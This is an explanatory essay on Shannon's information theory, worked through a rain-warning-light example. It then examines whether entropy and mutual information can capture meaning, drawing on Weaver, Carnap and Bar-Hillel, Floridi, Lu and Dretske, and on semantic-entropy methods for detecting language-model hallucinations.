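# Shannon's information theory and whether its quantities can say anything about meaning in learned systems

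## Shannon's theory and the quantities it defines

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much information a source produces, how far a code can compress it, and how much of it gets through a noisy channel. Claude Shannon set out most of its central quantities and theorems in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper from Bell Telephone Laboratories. The paper deals with telegraphs, telephones and television, and leaves aside what messages mean, which Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

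Philosophers have also used these quantities to explain how a signal can carry information about the world, and machine-learning researchers use them to train neural networks and to study the networks' internal states. People in both fields disagree about whether we can learn anything about meaning from these quantities, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly each quantity measures.

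### Source, channel, code and receiver

In Shannon's theory, a communication system has five parts. An information source selects a message from a set of possible messages. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, a channel carries the signal, and a receiver turns whatever arrives back into a message for the destination, which may be a person or a machine. Noise can alter the signal on the way. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) gives the example of conversation, in which the speaker's brain is the source, the vocal system is the transmitter, the air is the channel, and the listener's ear and auditory nerve are the receiver.

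A code is a rule that pairs messages with signals, such as letters with strings of 0s and 1s. An engineer must build the system before anyone knows which message the source will select, so the design depends on the whole set of possible messages and their probabilities. When the set holds N equally likely messages, selecting one produces log₂ N bits of information. A relay with two positions can store one bit. Three relays have eight joint positions and can store three bits. The logarithm is useful because it makes amounts of information add when numbers of possibilities multiply.

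### Surprisal and entropy

Real messages are seldom equally likely. The surprisal of an outcome x with probability p(x) is

log₂ 1/p(x)

so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy of a random variable X (a quantity whose value depends on chance) is its average surprisal:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

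Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about X if they know only the probabilities of its outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when all of them are equally likely. The entropy of a yes-or-no event depends only on the event's probability p, so it is usually written H(p). For example, H(0.1) is about 0.469 bits, and H(0.5) is 1 bit.

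Shannon showed that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. When a choice is made in stages, the uncertainties of the stages, each weighted by how often that stage arises, should add up to the uncertainty of the whole. For example, a choice among options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice between options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy is 1.46 bits either way. Shannon relied little on this derivation and thought the real justification for the definition lay in its consequences.

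### The source coding theorem

One consequence is that entropy limits how far a source can be compressed. For example, suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the others. A code with two binary digits per letter works, but Shannon gives one that is shorter on average: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each letter ends. The average length is 1.75 digits per letter, which equals the entropy of the source because each letter gets as many digits as it has bits of surprisal.

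The source coding theorem generalises this. By encoding long enough stretches of messages at once, a code can bring the average number of binary digits per symbol as close to the entropy as anyone likes, and no code from which the receiver can recover the messages does better than the entropy. The reason lies in how long sequences behave. Of all the sequences of N symbols that a source could emit, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^(NH) typical ones, where H is the entropy per symbol, and these are roughly equally likely. Numbering them takes about NH binary digits. The other sequences can have long, wasteful codewords, since they hardly ever occur. (A later part of the paper, the start of what is now rate-distortion theory, covers sources that the receiver needs to reproduce only approximately.)

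Dependence between symbols lowers the entropy further. Shannon estimated that English is about 50% redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. This means that the structure of the language determines about half of what a person writes. To show how such patterns build up, he also generated artificial English. In one sample, he chose each word according to how often it follows the previous word in real text, and the result included the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

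### The warning light: conditional entropy and mutual information

A simple example illustrates the quantities that involve two variables. It rains on half of all days. A warning light is supposed to be on when it rains and off when it is dry, and it is correct on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days. Let X be the weather and Y the state of the light.

Before looking at the light, a person is uncertain about the weather by H(X) = 1 bit. After looking, the person gives probability 0.9 to one kind of weather and 0.1 to the other, and the uncertainty that remains is H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. This remainder is the conditional entropy of the weather given the light, which in general is an average over all pairs of outcomes:

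H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ 1/p(x|y)

Shannon's name for it was equivocation. Mutual information is the difference that the light makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Mutual information also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X) and H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is therefore symmetric, so knowing the weather reduces uncertainty about the light by as much as knowing the light reduces uncertainty about the weather. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two variables are independent.

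Over 1,000 days, a warning light that is right nine times in ten supplies about 531 bits about the weather, not 900. An observer correcting its record would have to send about 469 more bits, enough to specify the days on which it was wrong. Shannon gives the example of a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong, which transmits information at 919 bits a second. Subtracting the errors would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. The same method would give a channel of pure noise a rate of 500 bits a second, since half of its digits match by luck, even though tossing a coin at the receiving end would do just as well.

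Mutual information is an average, and for some purposes the individual terms matter. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of one pair of outcomes compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(x,y) = log₂ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))

| Weather | Light | Probability | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | On | 0.45 | 0.848 |
| Rain | Off | 0.05 | −2.322 |
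| Dry | On | 0.05 | −2.322 |
| Dry | Off | 0.45 | 0.848 |

A positive value means the light's state has made the actual weather more probable. On a rainy day with the light off, the light's state has lowered the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.1, so the PMI is negative. Weighting each value by its probability and adding gives 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, which is again 0.531.

All of these figures depend on the weather as well as on the light. In a place where it rains on one day in ten, the same light's mutual information with the weather falls to 0.211 bits. The light still matches the weather 90% of the time, but when it comes on, the chance of rain is only 50%, because dry days so outnumber wet ones that false alarms are as common as correct warnings.

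### The channel coding theorem

Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the largest mutual information between input and output that any source can achieve, so capacity describes the channel apart from any particular source. A channel that flips each binary digit with a fixed probability α has capacity 1 − H(α). *Information Theory* (Roughan, 2013) derives this from the mutual information, which equals H(Y) − H(α), where Y is the output. H(Y) cannot exceed 1 bit because Y has only two values, and equally likely inputs reach that limit. For an error rate of 10%, the capacity is 0.531 bits per use, the same figure as for the light in the rainy town.

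Capacity would be of little interest if reliable communication over a noisy channel were impossible. Suppose someone sends digits by switching the light on and off, and it is still wrong one time in ten. An obvious remedy is to send each digit three times and take a majority vote at the other end. MacKay calculates in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that this reduces the error rate from 10% to about 3%, but also reduces the rate of transmission to a third. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which MacKay gives as the standard for a usable disk drive, takes about 60 repetitions, and on this pattern perfect reliability would take an infinite amount of time.

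By the channel coding theorem, some code makes the frequency of errors as small as desired at any rate below capacity. Above capacity, no code can do this, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds capacity. For a binary channel that flips each digit with probability 10%, a little over 1.88 uses per message digit are enough to reach any target error rate, provided the code works on long enough blocks. Shannon proved that good codes exist, without constructing one, by showing that the average error rate over a huge collection of randomly chosen codes is small, so at least one code in the collection must be good.

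### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose that a second lamp copies the first, and that the copying also fails one time in ten. The second lamp matches the weather when both steps work or both fail, which happens 82% of the time, and its mutual information with the weather is 0.320 bits. No cleverer copying mechanism could have raised it above 0.531. The data-processing inequality states this in general: if Z results from processing Y, and the processing has no other access to X, then

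I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Once someone knows the state of the first lamp, the second gives no further help in guessing the weather, so the two lamps together carry exactly I(X;Y) about it. The second lamp alone cannot carry more than the pair, because an additional observation never increases average uncertainty. Shannon points out in an appendix that the result covers random processing as well as fixed rules. It does assume that the second lamp has no other access to information about the weather. A second lamp that also received a barometer reading could easily carry more than 0.531 bits.

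If the processing loses nothing, the two sides are equal. In particular, renaming outcomes one for one changes neither entropy nor mutual information, a property called relabelling invariance. If the light were wired backwards, so that it came on in dry weather and went off in rain, its mutual information with the weather would still be 0.531 bits.

### Cross-entropy and the training of language models

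So far the probabilities have been the true ones. In practice a code rests on someone's estimate of them, and a bad estimate costs bits. If outcomes follow the distribution P and the code suits the distribution Q, the average code length is the cross-entropy

H(P,Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/Q(x)

and the excess over the entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)/Q(x)

so that H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q). Imagine a forecaster who believes that the warning light errs on 1 day in 100 and designs a code for its errors accordingly. The true rate is 1 in 10. The code then takes 0.677 bits a day where 0.469 would do, and the divergence is the difference, 0.208 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense: swapping the two error rates in the example gives 0.103 bits instead of 0.208. Mutual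 information is itself an average divergence, between what an observer believes about X after seeing Y and what the observer believed before.

Machine learning uses these quantities to train language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the surprisal of the actual next token. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the text's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. The average surprisal of texts from the training distribution is the cross-entropy between that distribution and the model. Training cannot change the entropy of the distribution, so it can lower the cross-entropy only by reducing the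 divergence.

The link to code length is exact enough to build a working compressor using arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains with the four-letter string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. The letter A gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that part for the second letter, and the letter I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the remaining interval equals the model's probability for the whole string, and a short binary number, here seven digits long, identifies that interval. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the string. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) states that the code exceeds the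 text's surprisal under the model by at most 2 bits, however long the text. An algorithm that minimises next-token loss therefore also minimises a code length.

Conversely, Mazor and colleagues prove that a compressor yields an equally good predictor if its codewords preserve the alphabetical order of the texts. Without that condition the equivalence fails, under the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Some sources then have a fast compressor that reaches the entropy exactly, but every fast predictor falls short on them by an amount that grows with the length of the text.

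### Description length

A receiver can decode such a message only with the model in hand. Strictly, then, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, the bits for the model's parameters belong in the total. A two-part description length counts both:

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data given the model, which for a probabilistic model is log₂ 1/P(D|M). The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest sum, L(M) + L(D|M). A richer model usually increases L(M) and reduces L(D|M).

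Suppose a receiver already has a record of the warning light and a sender wants to transmit the weather. Without a model, this takes 1 bit a day. With the model "the light is wrong with probability 0.1", it takes 0.469 bits a day, plus a fixed number of bits, say 10, to state the error rate. Over 1,000 days, the total with the model is 479 bits instead of 1,000. Over 10 days, it is about 15 bits instead of 10, so the message is shorter without the model. The two totals are equal at about 19 days.

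With neural networks, the description of the model can be much larger than the compressed data. Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia text with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The text shrank to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Including the model's parameters, at two bytes each, brought the total to 1,408.9%. A network with only 3.2 million parameters, which the team had trained on a tenth of that text, reached 17.7% with its parameters included. A model as large as Llama 2 can reduce the total size only when it compresses far more than one gigabyte of data.

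*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, by Grünwald, treats learning as the search for regularities that allow such savings, and compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, and this statistical regularity allows compression to about 7,200 bits. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this number for every sequence, so practical methods use a restricted family of models and a chosen way of encoding them. The choice affects L(M), which Grünwald considers a weakness of the simple two-part version.

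Another method, the prequential code, avoids encoding the model at all. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol between a sender and a receiver who start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of data, both train on it, the sender encodes the next block with the improved network, and so on. The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent any parameters.

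### Representations, and three different questions

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called its representation of that input, a standard term in machine learning that does not by itself settle whether the numbers stand for anything. Representations vary with the input, so a sentence about rain produces a different list from a sentence about taxes. The network's parameters change during training but then stay the same for every input. Yang and colleagues note that research on compression in neural networks has treated parameters and representations separately, with different measures for each. In a network where each layer receives only the output of the previous one, the data-processing inequality implies that a later layer's representation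 cannot have more mutual information with the weather, or with anything else outside the network, than the input has.

We can ask how much information such a pattern, or the warning light, carries. The light carries 0.531 bits about the weather, which we can calculate from the joint probabilities alone.

The state's content is a separate question. The light correlates with humid air and wet streets as well as with rain. Asking about its content means asking which of these it signals, what condition it represents that thing as being in, and whether it can misrepresent, for example by being on when the sky is clear.

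What a system has learned is a separate question. The light has learned nothing, since somebody wired it to behave as it does, whereas a network that predicts rain from pressure readings has learned something from its data. Entropy does not measure this learning. The coin-toss sequence has the highest entropy of Grünwald's three but contains no pattern to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes the question as how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

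## The view that information measures say how much and never what

The simplest view is that Shannon's quantities have no bearing on meaning. On this view, a figure such as 0.531 bits measures how closely a light and the weather go together, but neither the figure nor its calculation identifies what the light means when it comes on. People who hold this view can quote Shannon, but a short piece of mathematics supports it better.

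### Shannon's remark and Weaver's three levels

In the introduction to his 1948 paper, Shannon says that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to "certain physical or conceptual entities". He calls meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem because the equipment must work for every message a sender might select. A telegraph line, for example, must carry a false report as accurately as a true one. Shannon did not claim that the theory is useless for studying meaning.

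The mathematician Warren Weaver sorted the problems of communication into three levels in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). Level A concerns how accurately a system can transmit symbols, Level B how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and Level C how effectively that meaning influences conduct. An observer who cannot tell whether the warning light is on has a Level A problem. One who sees that it is on but thinks it means sunshine has a Level B problem, and one who understands the warning but still leaves the umbrella at home has a Level C problem.

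Weaver held that Shannon's theory applies directly only to Level A. Suppose a sender must choose between two equally likely messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The choice produces one bit. That bit describes the range of messages the sender could have chosen, so it belongs to the whole situation and not to either message. A meaningful message and a nonsensical one can therefore be equal in information.

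Weaver suspected that the division into levels was artificial. Part of his argument is hard to dispute, because meaning reaches a receiver only through signals, so limits on signals also limit meaning. A light with two states cannot distinguish three kinds of weather at one glance, whatever its states are taken to mean. Weaver also suggested that a theory covering all three levels would need only minor additions to Shannon's diagram. One was a "semantic receiver", which decodes the message a second time to suit the audience, and another was semantic noise, which distorts the meaning in ways the source did not intend. But nobody could build a semantic receiver without already knowing which meanings go with which messages, and Weaver gave no method for working this out from the probabilities. He compared the engineering theory to a discreet telegraph clerk who accepts every telegram and ignores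 whether it is sad or joyous. He thought it had cleared the way for "a real theory of meaning", but not that it already provided one.

By the mid-1950s, researchers in many other fields had taken up Shannon's ideas. *TMI*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, recounts that in 1955 the chairman of a group of radio engineers asked whether they should extend their interests to biology, psychology and linguistic theory. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon", warning that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow experimental work, because applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". The information theorist Robert Fano, who disliked the name "information theory" as much as Shannon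 did, complained that people took it for a theory about information when it was about the transmission of information.

These are the opinions of people who knew the theory well. They do not amount to an argument that content is beyond its reach.

### The argument from relabelling

Relabelling invariance supplies that argument, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose someone renames the values of Y by a one-to-one rule f, so that each old name y gets its own new name f(y). Let Y′ be the renamed variable and p′ the probabilities under the new names. Renaming things does not change how often they happen, so p′(f(y)) = p(y) and p′(x,f(y)) = p(x,y). Therefore

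I(X;Y′) = Σ p′(x,f(y)) log₂ p′(x,f(y)) / (p(x)p′(f(y)))

= Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) = I(X;Y)

The two sums contain the same terms, perhaps in a different order. The same reasoning covers entropy, conditional entropy and the renaming of X.

Suppose two towns have the same weather and identical warning lights, wired in the same way. People in the first town have agreed that "on" means rain and "off" means dry, and people in the second have agreed on the reverse. The light is right on 90% of days in the first town and 10% in the second, but its mutual information with the weather is 0.531 bits in both. That figure is correct because a visitor who knew how the light behaved and ignored the local convention could predict the weather equally well in either town.

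The two lights have the same mutual information with the weather but opposite contents, so the content of a signal does not depend only on mutual information. Mutual information also stays the same when the values of X are renamed. If a lamp that monitors the door of a safe has the same joint probabilities with "open" and "shut" as the warning light has with "rain" and "dry", it also carries 0.531 bits. Mutual information therefore does not determine what a signal is about or what it indicates.

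This is a strong argument, but it applies only to quantities that ignore names. Someone who has the full table of probabilities, with its rows and columns labelled, can see that "on" raises the probability of rain and lowers that of dry weather. The philosopher Alistair Isaac has replied on these lines that content is latent in the theory, in the individual log ratios that averaging discards. A defender of the silent view will point out that whoever drew up the table had to write "rain" at the head of a row. (With thousands of signals instead of two, the relations among them might rule out most ways of swapping the names, but whether they could rule out all of them is a separate dispute.)

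### Carnap and Bar-Hillel's logical measure

Anyone who accepts the argument can still try to measure semantic information by starting with sentences that already have a meaning. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel did this in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) for simple artificial languages with finitely many names and properties. An atomic sentence ascribes one property to one named thing. A state description specifies whether each atomic sentence is true or false, so it describes one complete way the world could be, as far as the language can express it.

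Take a language with only two atomic sentences, p ("today is rainy") and q ("today is a Tuesday"). It has four state descriptions: both sentences are true, only p is true, only q is true, or neither is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the content of a sentence by the states that it excludes, so the content of p consists of the two states in which today is not rainy. (Strictly, they use the negations of those state descriptions.) To measure the amount, they give each state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The logical probability m(s) of a sentence s is the total weight of the states in which s is true, and the amount of information in bits is

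inf(s) = log₂ 1/m(s)

In this language, the four states have equal weights.

| Sentence | States in which it is true | Logical probability | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| not p | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| p and q | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| p or q | 3 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| p or not p | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| p and not p | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The formula looks like Shannon's surprisal, but its probability comes from the language rather than from any record of events. Here q has a logical probability of 1/2, although only one day in seven is a Tuesday.

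Two sentences together can carry more information than the sum of their separate amounts, depending on how their contents overlap. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine a language with six properties and therefore 64 possible kinds of thing. One sentence narrows an object down to 32 kinds, and another narrows it down to a different 32, with just one kind in common. Each sentence carries 1 bit, but together they identify the object's kind exactly, which amounts to 6 bits. Calculating that total requires knowing which kinds each sentence excludes.

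Meaning thus enters the theory at the start, with the language. The number of bits does not capture it, since p and "not p" contradict each other but both carry 1 bit. Only their contents, the sets of states they exclude, distinguish them. This is a strong example for the view that information measures capture how much and never what, because even a theory that its inventors place "wholly within semantics" needs one object for what a sentence says and another for how much it says.

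The weights are also a choice. Carnap and Bar-Hillel illustrate this with a census of three people, each either male or female and either young or old, which gives 64 state descriptions. If all 64 have the same weight, learning that two of the people are young does not raise the probability that the third is young, and no one could learn anything about the future from experience. For ordinary scientific reasoning, they therefore prefer weights that favour uniform populations. These weights change the number of bits that some sentences carry.

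Logical and mathematical truths carry no information on this theory. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept that "17 × 19 = 323" may be news to some people, but their measure applies to an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. The theory's treatment of contradictions has troubled philosophers more. A contradiction excludes every state, so it has the greatest possible content and infinitely many bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". This did not concern them, because they did not require information to be true.

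### Floridi's truth requirement

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, named this result the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox. By Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". Floridi concluded in 2004 that the theory was wrong to treat truth as separate from information, and proposed that only true content should count as information. If a rain warning light were on during a dry day, it would then carry misinformation rather than information that it is raining.

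Floridi's measure starts from a particular situation that a statement is supposed to describe, and from the statement's distance θ from that situation. A perfectly accurate statement has θ = 0. True statements have positive distances, which grow as the statements become vaguer and reach 1 for a tautology. False statements have negative distances, down to −1 for a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the resulting formula for the degree of informativeness:

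ι = 1 − θ²

A tautology and a contradiction both score 0, which removes the paradox. If nine people are in a library, "there is someone in the library" and "there are 9 or 10 people in the library" are both true, but the second is much closer to the situation.

If information must be true, a false statement carries none, even when it is more useful than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false estimate of 201 would help more than the true statement that between 100 and 200 people are coming. Floridi allows for this by distinguishing information from informativeness, which a false statement can have. Other philosophers measure information by closeness to the truth instead, so a false statement that is close to true still carries some.

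Whichever of these is right, the measure needs more semantic input than Carnap and Bar-Hillel's did, because calculating θ requires knowing what a statement says, which situation it is about and whether it is true. In *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information*, Adriaans rejects the whole approach and argues that modern information theory can reconstruct truth, knowledge and meaning without a separate concept of semantic information. If Adriaans is right, the reconstruction must use something that relabelling changes, since the lights in the two towns differ in meaning and truth but not in entropy or mutual information.

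### Lu's truth functions

A more recent theory keeps Shannon's probabilities and adds meanings. Chenguang Lu's *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) represents the meaning of a label y by a truth function T(y|x), which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the label is true of each case x. For "adult", the function jumps from 0 to 1 at age 18, while for "elderly" it rises gradually. For the pointer on a satellite-navigation map, it is a bell curve around the position shown, because the pointer is less true the further it is from the traveller.

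The average of T(y|x) over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs, is the label's logical probability T(y). When someone applies the label y to the case x, the information in bits is

log₂ T(y|x) / T(y)

A label scores highest when it is true and would be true of few other cases. The score is negative when the label fits the case worse than it fits cases on average, so a false statement can leave its audience worse off than if nothing had been said. Lu counts this as an advantage over Carnap and Bar-Hillel, whose measure gives a sentence the same number of bits whether it is true or false, and over Floridi, whose measure does not give false predictions negative values.

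In the town where "on" means rain, suppose that T(on|rain) = 1 and T(on|dry) = 0. Half of all days are rainy, so T(on) = 0.5 and a correct warning carries 1 bit. A false alarm carries minus infinity, so a single one makes the light's average minus infinity. A truth function with T(on|dry) = 1/9 allows for mistakes. T(on) is then 0.556, a correct warning carries 0.848 bits and a false alarm carries −2.322. These are the pointwise mutual information values of the original light. With "off" treated in the same way, they average 0.531 bits.

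In the other town, "on" means dry, so its truth function is 1 for dry days and 1/9 for rainy ones. The wiring is the same, so the light's score is now −2.322 bits on nine days out of ten.

| | "On" means rain | "On" means dry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days on which the light is right | 90% | 10% |
| Mutual information | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Lu's average information | 0.531 bits | −2.005 bits |

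Because its calculation includes each town's convention as a truth function, Lu's measure captures the difference that mutual information misses.

Lu also has a way to get truth functions without asking anyone about conventions, which is to learn them from usage. The formula divides the probability of the label in each case by its highest probability in any case:

T(y|x) = P(y|x) / max P(y|x)

For the warning light, this gives 1 for rain and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for dry weather, and the forgiving truth function uses these values. Lu shows that the average semantic information never exceeds the mutual information, and that the two are equal when the truth functions match usage in this way.

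This is a more serious challenge to the silent view, since the meanings now come out of the probabilities. However, the formula gives the same result in both towns, because the two lights behave identically. In the second town it would conclude that "on" means rain and that the light is mostly right, although everyone who lives there takes "on" to mean dry and the light is mostly wrong. A method that reads meaning off usage has difficulty with a signal that is usually false. It works better for words such as "elderly", which competent speakers mostly apply correctly, but those speakers knew what the word meant when they produced the data. (Lu notes a different limitation, that the theory's way of representing meaning has not kept pace with deep learning on complex data.)

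### Semantic entropy

The problem arises in practice when researchers try to detect hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. A model that is uncertain of an answer will often give different answers when asked the same question several times, so the entropy of its answers might serve as a warning. But a model can phrase one answer in many ways, and the entropy of the exact wording counts each phrasing as a different outcome. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to address this, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 *Nature* study.

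*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher samples several answers to the same question. A second model, the judge, compares each new answer with a representative of every group formed so far. The answer joins a group if the judge finds that it and the group's representative entail each other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. Otherwise it starts a new group. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a group is its share of the answers, and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of those shares.

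Suppose a model gives five answers when asked for the capital of France: "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris", "Lyon" and "It is Lyon". All five strings are different, so their entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If we group the answers by meaning, three name Paris and two name Lyon, and the entropy of the shares 3/5 and 2/5 is 0.97 bits.

The formula is the same in both cases, so the difference between 2.32 and 0.97 bits comes entirely from the judge. A judge that failed to match the long Paris answer with the two short ones would produce a third figure. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead groups answers by whether each one entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a particular claim. If the claim were "The capital of France is Paris", this would again give 0.97 bits. If it were "The capital of France is in France", a judge that applied some geography would put all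 five answers in one group.

| Grouping | Shares | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 1/5 each | 2.32 |
| Two-way entailment, with one Paris answer misjudged | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1.52 |
| Two-way entailment | 3/5, 2/5 | 0.97 |
| Stance towards "The capital of France is in France" | 1 | 0 |

Researchers vary how they judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, substituted one entailment model for another because the usual one would not run on its software, but kept the same entropy calculation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaced entailment with embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers, and grouped answers whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.75. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes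 methods that use degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Each approach has a different standard for what counts as the same meaning, and researchers must choose one before they can calculate the shares that go into the entropy formula.

Once the answers are grouped, swapping the groups' labels leaves the entropy unchanged, as it did for the warning light. Three answers of Lyon and two of Paris would also give 0.97 bits, and five answers of Lyon would give zero, as would five of Paris. Low semantic entropy by itself shows only that the answers agree with one another, though *HalluScan* takes it to suggest "factual grounding".

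Recent tests suggest that this is a large practical problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested hallucination detectors on seven sets of questions and four language models, usually with ten answers per question. It grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, using a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 chosen separately for each set. Depending on the set, all of a model's answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which it hallucinated. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases, as it is when a model consistently gives the right answer.

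On GPT-5.4, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, standard semantic entropy did little better than chance. Pawar and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a hallucinated case above a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. On a set of financial summaries where it scored 0.49, a version that used the same embeddings but measured degrees of similarity instead of applying a threshold scored 0.75. That version also used a different entropy formula, so the finer measure of similarity may not account for all of the improvement. A detector that ignored meaning, and combined the model's uncertainty about individual tokens with how much its confidence varied between answers, scored higher than standard semantic entropy on all seven sets, although some of the gaps were too small to be conclusive.

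The entailment model that judges sameness of meaning in many of these studies, deberta-large-mnli, learned the task from sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing, contradicting or neutral. A defender of the view that information measures capture only quantity can therefore attribute the semantics to the people who wrote the labels. But before it was trained on those labels, the model had acquired most of its knowledge of language by learning to predict hidden words in ordinary text, which it did by minimising a cross-entropy.

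## The view that the probabilities themselves carry meaning

Several philosophers reply to the relabelling argument that Shannon's theory has always had a semantics, because the probabilities behind its averages carry content. They mean content of the kind that smoke has about fire.

### Natural meaning and Dretske's demand for certainty

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. "Those spots mean measles" is a claim about natural meaning, which rests on a regular connection between spots and measles. Grice held that the claim is true only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell have a non-natural meaning, that the bus is full. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, trace this meaning to a convention. If a distracted driver rings three times in a nearly empty bus, the rings still mean that the bus is full. The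 warning light has both kinds of meaning, since it correlates with rain and the townspeople have agreed to treat it as a rain warning.

Fred Dretske used probability to define natural meaning in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He compared Shannon's measure to the size of a bucket. *An Information Taxonomy* explains that the size limits how much the bucket can hold but doesn't show what is in it. Dretske therefore added a definition to identify the contents. As Scarantino words it in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, a signal carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal and some background knowledge, but less than 1 given the background knowledge alone. The background knowledge matters because someone told that John is at neither the gym nor the office can work out that he is at the bar if they already know he is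 at one of the three, but not if they know nothing about him.

The warning light fails this test, because it makes rain only 90% probable. One of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty was that he wanted to define knowledge as belief caused by information, and nobody can know something false. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, describes two others. First, if a signal carries the information that another signal has occurred, it should also carry whatever information the other one carries. If 90% were enough, the warning light would carry the information that it is raining, and a second light that copies it with 90% accuracy would carry the information that the first is on. But the second light would make rain only 82% probable, so it would not carry the information that it is raining. Second, a signal that carries two pieces of information should carry their conjunction.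 If a signal makes rain 90% probable and, independently, a late train 90% probable, it makes the combination only 81% probable. Any threshold below 1 leads to similar failures.

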